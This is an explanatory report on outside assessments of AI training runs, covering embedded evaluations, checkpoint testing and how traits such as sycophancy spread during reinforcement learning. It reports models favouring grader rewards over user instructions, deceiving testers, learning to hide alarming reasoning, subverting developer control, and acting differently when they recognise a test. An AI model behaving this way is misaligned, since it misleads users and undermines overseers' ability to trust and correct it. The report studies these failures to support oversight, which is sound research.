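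There is some evidence that relevant dispositions change during training. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that its joint research with OpenAI found models could increasingly favour what a grader would reward over users' instructions as reinforcement learning progressed. However, in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. The change may depend on the model or on how developers train it, so neither result can replace testing another training run.

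### Assessments by outsiders

Apollo Research proposes that outside organisations routinely carry out training-run assessments, which examine how a model developed as well as the finished model. These assessments would have three parts. Checkpoint evaluations test the model at intermediate stages. Data inspections look at the examples, tasks and rewards that shaped the model, and at its recorded attempts. Process reviews examine what the developers noticed during the run and how they responded.

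When a model deceives testers in an artificial scenario, the test doesn't show whether the model did the same in training and was rewarded for it. Developers can find out by inspecting the training data. If the cause is one faulty dataset, they can remove it fairly easily, but a slight pressure towards deception across hundreds of tasks would be much harder to correct.

Process reviews address a problem that can arise when developers repeatedly correct a model's reasoning. Suppose developers notice alarming statements in the reasoning and add training examples of more acceptable reasoning. The statements disappear, but others appear later, so the developers add more examples. Each decision may be reasonable, but after enough rounds the developers have in effect trained the model to hide what alarmed them. A record of the final dataset would not show how many times they made these corrections.

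Developers should involve outsiders for three reasons. Developers have little commercial incentive to look for a problem that customers can't see. The public has no good reason to trust a company's conclusions when the evidence is secret. And an outside group can build specialist knowledge by working with several developers. Apollo Research intends to offer these assessments, so it stands to benefit from the proposal, but the point about trust would apply to any competent assessor.

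The main obstacle is giving outside assessors access without exposing developers' secrets. Developers can protect secrets that are valuable only in bulk, such as millions of training examples, by keeping the analysis on their own computers and limiting what leaves. This doesn't work for a secret short enough to remember, such as an improvement to an algorithm. Apollo Research therefore suggests starting with tests that developers run on an outsider's behalf, then moving on to data from old training runs or from between two neighbouring checkpoints whose behaviour differs sharply.

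OpenAI has started to provide some of this access. In November 2026 it announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Six people from Apollo will work inside the company for four months. They will examine whether training encouraged models to subvert their developers' control, whether tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it has happened in internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, with access to checkpoints, recorded attempts and monitoring records.

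Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that they will get less access than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised, which was the same access as employees. OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can explain how the removals affect its conclusions, so readers will at least know where the evidence is incomplete.

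### How traits spread during reinforcement learning

Checkpoint tests can show that a disposition has become more common, but not why. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a method called Trait Selection Decomposition. The method measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that developers can correct the cause of a bad disposition instead of only its symptoms.

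A related paper from November works out how a trait can spread although nobody rewards it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, start from the fact that reinforcement learning makes some answers more probable and others less. Let *s* be the amount of a trait in an answer, and let *ω* be the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. If the way of scoring the trait stays the same, the average level of the trait changes by

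Cov(*ω*, *s*),

the covariance between the two. This is a form of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait.

For example, suppose a model flatters the user in 40 of every 100 answers. Of those 40 answers, 30 are correct, and of the other 60, 30 are correct. The reward depends only on correctness, and one training step multiplies the probability of every correct answer by 1.1 and of every wrong answer by 0.85. The share of flattering answers then rises from 40 to 41.5 per cent (0.30 × 1.1 + 0.10 × 0.85 = 0.415), because flattering answers happened to be correct more often than the others.

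Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a language model with half a billion parameters. The model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with another person's suggested answer, such as "D". The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct, and the suggestions were right between 10 and 90 per cent of the time, depending on the run. To measure sycophancy, the researchers changed one wrong suggestion to another and recorded how much the model's answers shifted to match. The equation's estimates closely matched the changes they measured directly.

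The equation is true by definition when the trait's scoring stays fixed, so this match mainly shows that researchers can estimate the equation's terms accurately from a limited number of answers. Because the calculation uses the model's probabilities from after each update, it explains a change that has already happened and doesn't forecast the next one.

Selection can amplify only behaviour that already occurs, so a trait that later becomes common may exist in a small share of answers at an early checkpoint. Testers can look for it then, but if it occurs once in 10,000 answers, they need about 30,000 answers for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. They would also need to suspect that the trait might matter, since the reward would not reveal it.

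### Cost, early checkpoints and later improvements

Full assessments take too much work to repeat at every stage. Testing every 500 steps in a run of 100,000 steps means 200 tests, which would take 400 working days if each needed two days of expert work. Developers can instead run quick automatic measurements at most checkpoints and do a full assessment only when one of these measurements crosses a warning level. The amount of warning developers get then depends on the automatic measurements, because an ability that they miss will not trigger a full assessment.

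Testing during training may delay a release less than the amount of work suggests. Apollo Research points out that testing a finished model holds up its release, while assessors can study earlier checkpoints as training continues. That advantage disappears if developers have to pause training to make time to respond.

Early checkpoints are also hard to test fairly. A model that has only been pretrained may continue a question with more questions instead of answering it, so its score reflects a lack of conversational training as much as a lack of ability. Brief fine-tuning before each test reduces this problem, but it makes testing more expensive and may teach the model the skill that testers want to detect. At any stage, a model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, which can make the results misleading.

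New tools can add abilities to a model after its last checkpoint, as Zhang and colleagues showed with a self-modifying coding agent. Developers therefore need to repeat their tests when people find better ways to use a model. If the new results are worrying, a company that runs the model on its own computers can restrict access. Companies cannot take back published parameters, so before publishing them they need a safety margin large enough to cover tools that nobody has built yet.
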